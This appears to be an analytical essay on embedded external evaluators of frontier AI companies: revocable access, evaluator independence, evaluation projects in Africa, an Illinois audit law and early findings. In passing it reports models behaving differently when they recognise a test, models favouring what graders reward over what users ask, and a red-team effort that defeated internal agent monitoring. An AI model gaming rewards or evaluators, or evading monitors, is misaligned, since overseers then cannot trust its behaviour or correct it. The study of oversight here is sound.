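Evaluators used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on the monitoring and procedures around the model, which an outsider who can only chat with the model cannot inspect. And a model that recognises that it is being tested may behave differently.

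Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The Hugging Face breach is still a very good example of the first reason. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model, a research model, so pre-release testing would never have covered it. The experiments on access also showed that an auditor who gets answers secondhand can't verify them from the answers alone, which is another reason to let evaluators run tests on the company's own systems.

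More access does not guarantee a good evaluation. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests also matter. Embedded teams tend to do badly on repeatability because nobody outside the company can rerun their tests.

### Access by permission

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre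 that hosts some of those employees.

The complaint about revocable access seems to me the strongest of these, and declining payment does not answer it. METR is funded by donations, so if it lost a company's goodwill it would not lose a fee, but it would lose the access it needs to do this kind of work. An embedded evaluator has to stay welcome to get the next assessment, much as the factory auditors in Gujarat had to please their clients to get the next contract.

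The Hugging Face report contains rare direct evidence of this pressure. In a footnote, the investigators wrote that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive claims. The admission makes the rest of the report more credible, but it also shows that the company's power to refuse a future investigation had some influence on what the public read, and no second team has checked how much.

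#### Safeguards

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes safeguards that would make auditors less dependent on the company's permission, including random sampling of logs and unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access. The new agreements partly reduce this dependence. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can draw the unfavourable inference themselves. Transluce can take disagreements with OpenAI about access or redactions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the board of the foundation and has no duty to Transluce or the public comparable to a regulator's.

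OpenAI must also approve each Transluce staff member who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Anyone handling unreleased models needs some vetting, but a company could use the same power to keep out the examiners it finds most inconvenient. Transluce would therefore do well to include rejected staff in the refusals it reports.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing models. Lack of influence was also the most common complaint among auditors in the 2022 survey.

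### Designing a test without controlling the equipment

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of dependence in a different setting. They distinguish design authority, the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs. They counted an evaluator as holding infrastructure authority only if no provider could withdraw these resources at will during the funded period.

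They applied this to twelve African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025. Three researchers coded each case separately, then resolved their differences. In eight of the projects, they could judge how independent the African participants were.

| Who designed the test | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others | Others | 1 | None |
| Shared | Others | 1 | Minimal |
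| African team | Others | 3 | Partial |
| African team | Shared | 1 | Partial |
| African team | African team | 2 | High |

Two of the other four gave no African author a part in the design or analysis, and two assessed documents without running any model. Evaluators who had authority over the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partially independent.

The link between independence and infrastructure is partly built into the definitions, as the researchers acknowledge. They define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests, so a team that could not run its own tests could hardly have scored "high". Eight cases are also too few for any statistical conclusion.

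Individual cases show that money is not always the obstacle. SAfriSenti, one of the two highly independent projects, used university hardware and some inexpensive cloud computing, with no outside funding. A fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona used scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer graphics card. Those hospitals lacked a say in the study for reasons other than the price of computers.

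Adan and colleagues then looked at three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes, to see whether the pattern was limited to poorer countries. In each test, the institutes that led it also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. There is also no record of Canada running a model in any of the tests, so national income does not explain the division of work. The documents don't show whether either country chose its role.

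The automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but had no control over the scoring tools. The study suggests a practical drawback of separating the people who understand a test from those who run it, though it does not show that this separation caused the errors.

Embedded evaluators are in a similar position to the teams that designed their own tests but depended on others to run them. METR can choose what to look for in OpenAI's training run, while OpenAI owns the model, the computers and the records. An evaluator could avoid this dependence by running an unreleased model on its own machines, but few companies would allow that. Alternatively, a law could stop companies from withdrawing access at will.

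### A legal duty from 2028

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer subject to the law might dismiss one auditor but would still need an audit, which partly answers Gyges's objection.

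New York City and the European Union also made audits compulsory, but let the client choose and pay the auditor. METR and Transluce would probably satisfy a definition of independence like New York's, because they take no fee. But such a definition would not address the pressure that the Hugging Face investigators described, which came from wanting to be invited back.

### Faults found so far

The clearest case so far of an outside evaluator finding problems is a three-week exercise in which a METR staff member tried to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and discovered several novel vulnerabilities. An outsider with only a customer account could not have done this, because customers do not use those systems. Anthropic had strong reasons to look for such weaknesses itself, so the result also supports the old argument for having a second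 reviewer.

The Hugging Face investigation is harder to classify. The public learned a great deal about the agents from the report, but OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation at the time, and OpenAI's later report drew partly on the outsiders' work. Readers of the two reports can't easily tell which facts OpenAI would otherwise have missed or kept to itself.

Outside review can also influence a company's written safety case. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating research and development. It published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to make the revisions to the public report that were anticipated in the update.

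Apollo Research lists a finding from earlier joint work with OpenAI that models can increasingly favour what their graders reward over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI's own researchers helped to find this serious fault, so the finding is better evidence for collaboration than for independence.

The larger pilots at OpenAI have only just begun, and Apollo's will run into 2027. If their reports list few faults, it will be hard to tell whether the systems are sound or the examinations were weak. The companies could help by planting a few faults in their monitoring systems, as *AuditBench* did with models, without telling the evaluators. If a team caught two of ten planted faults, a clean report from that team would be weak evidence that the system was sound.
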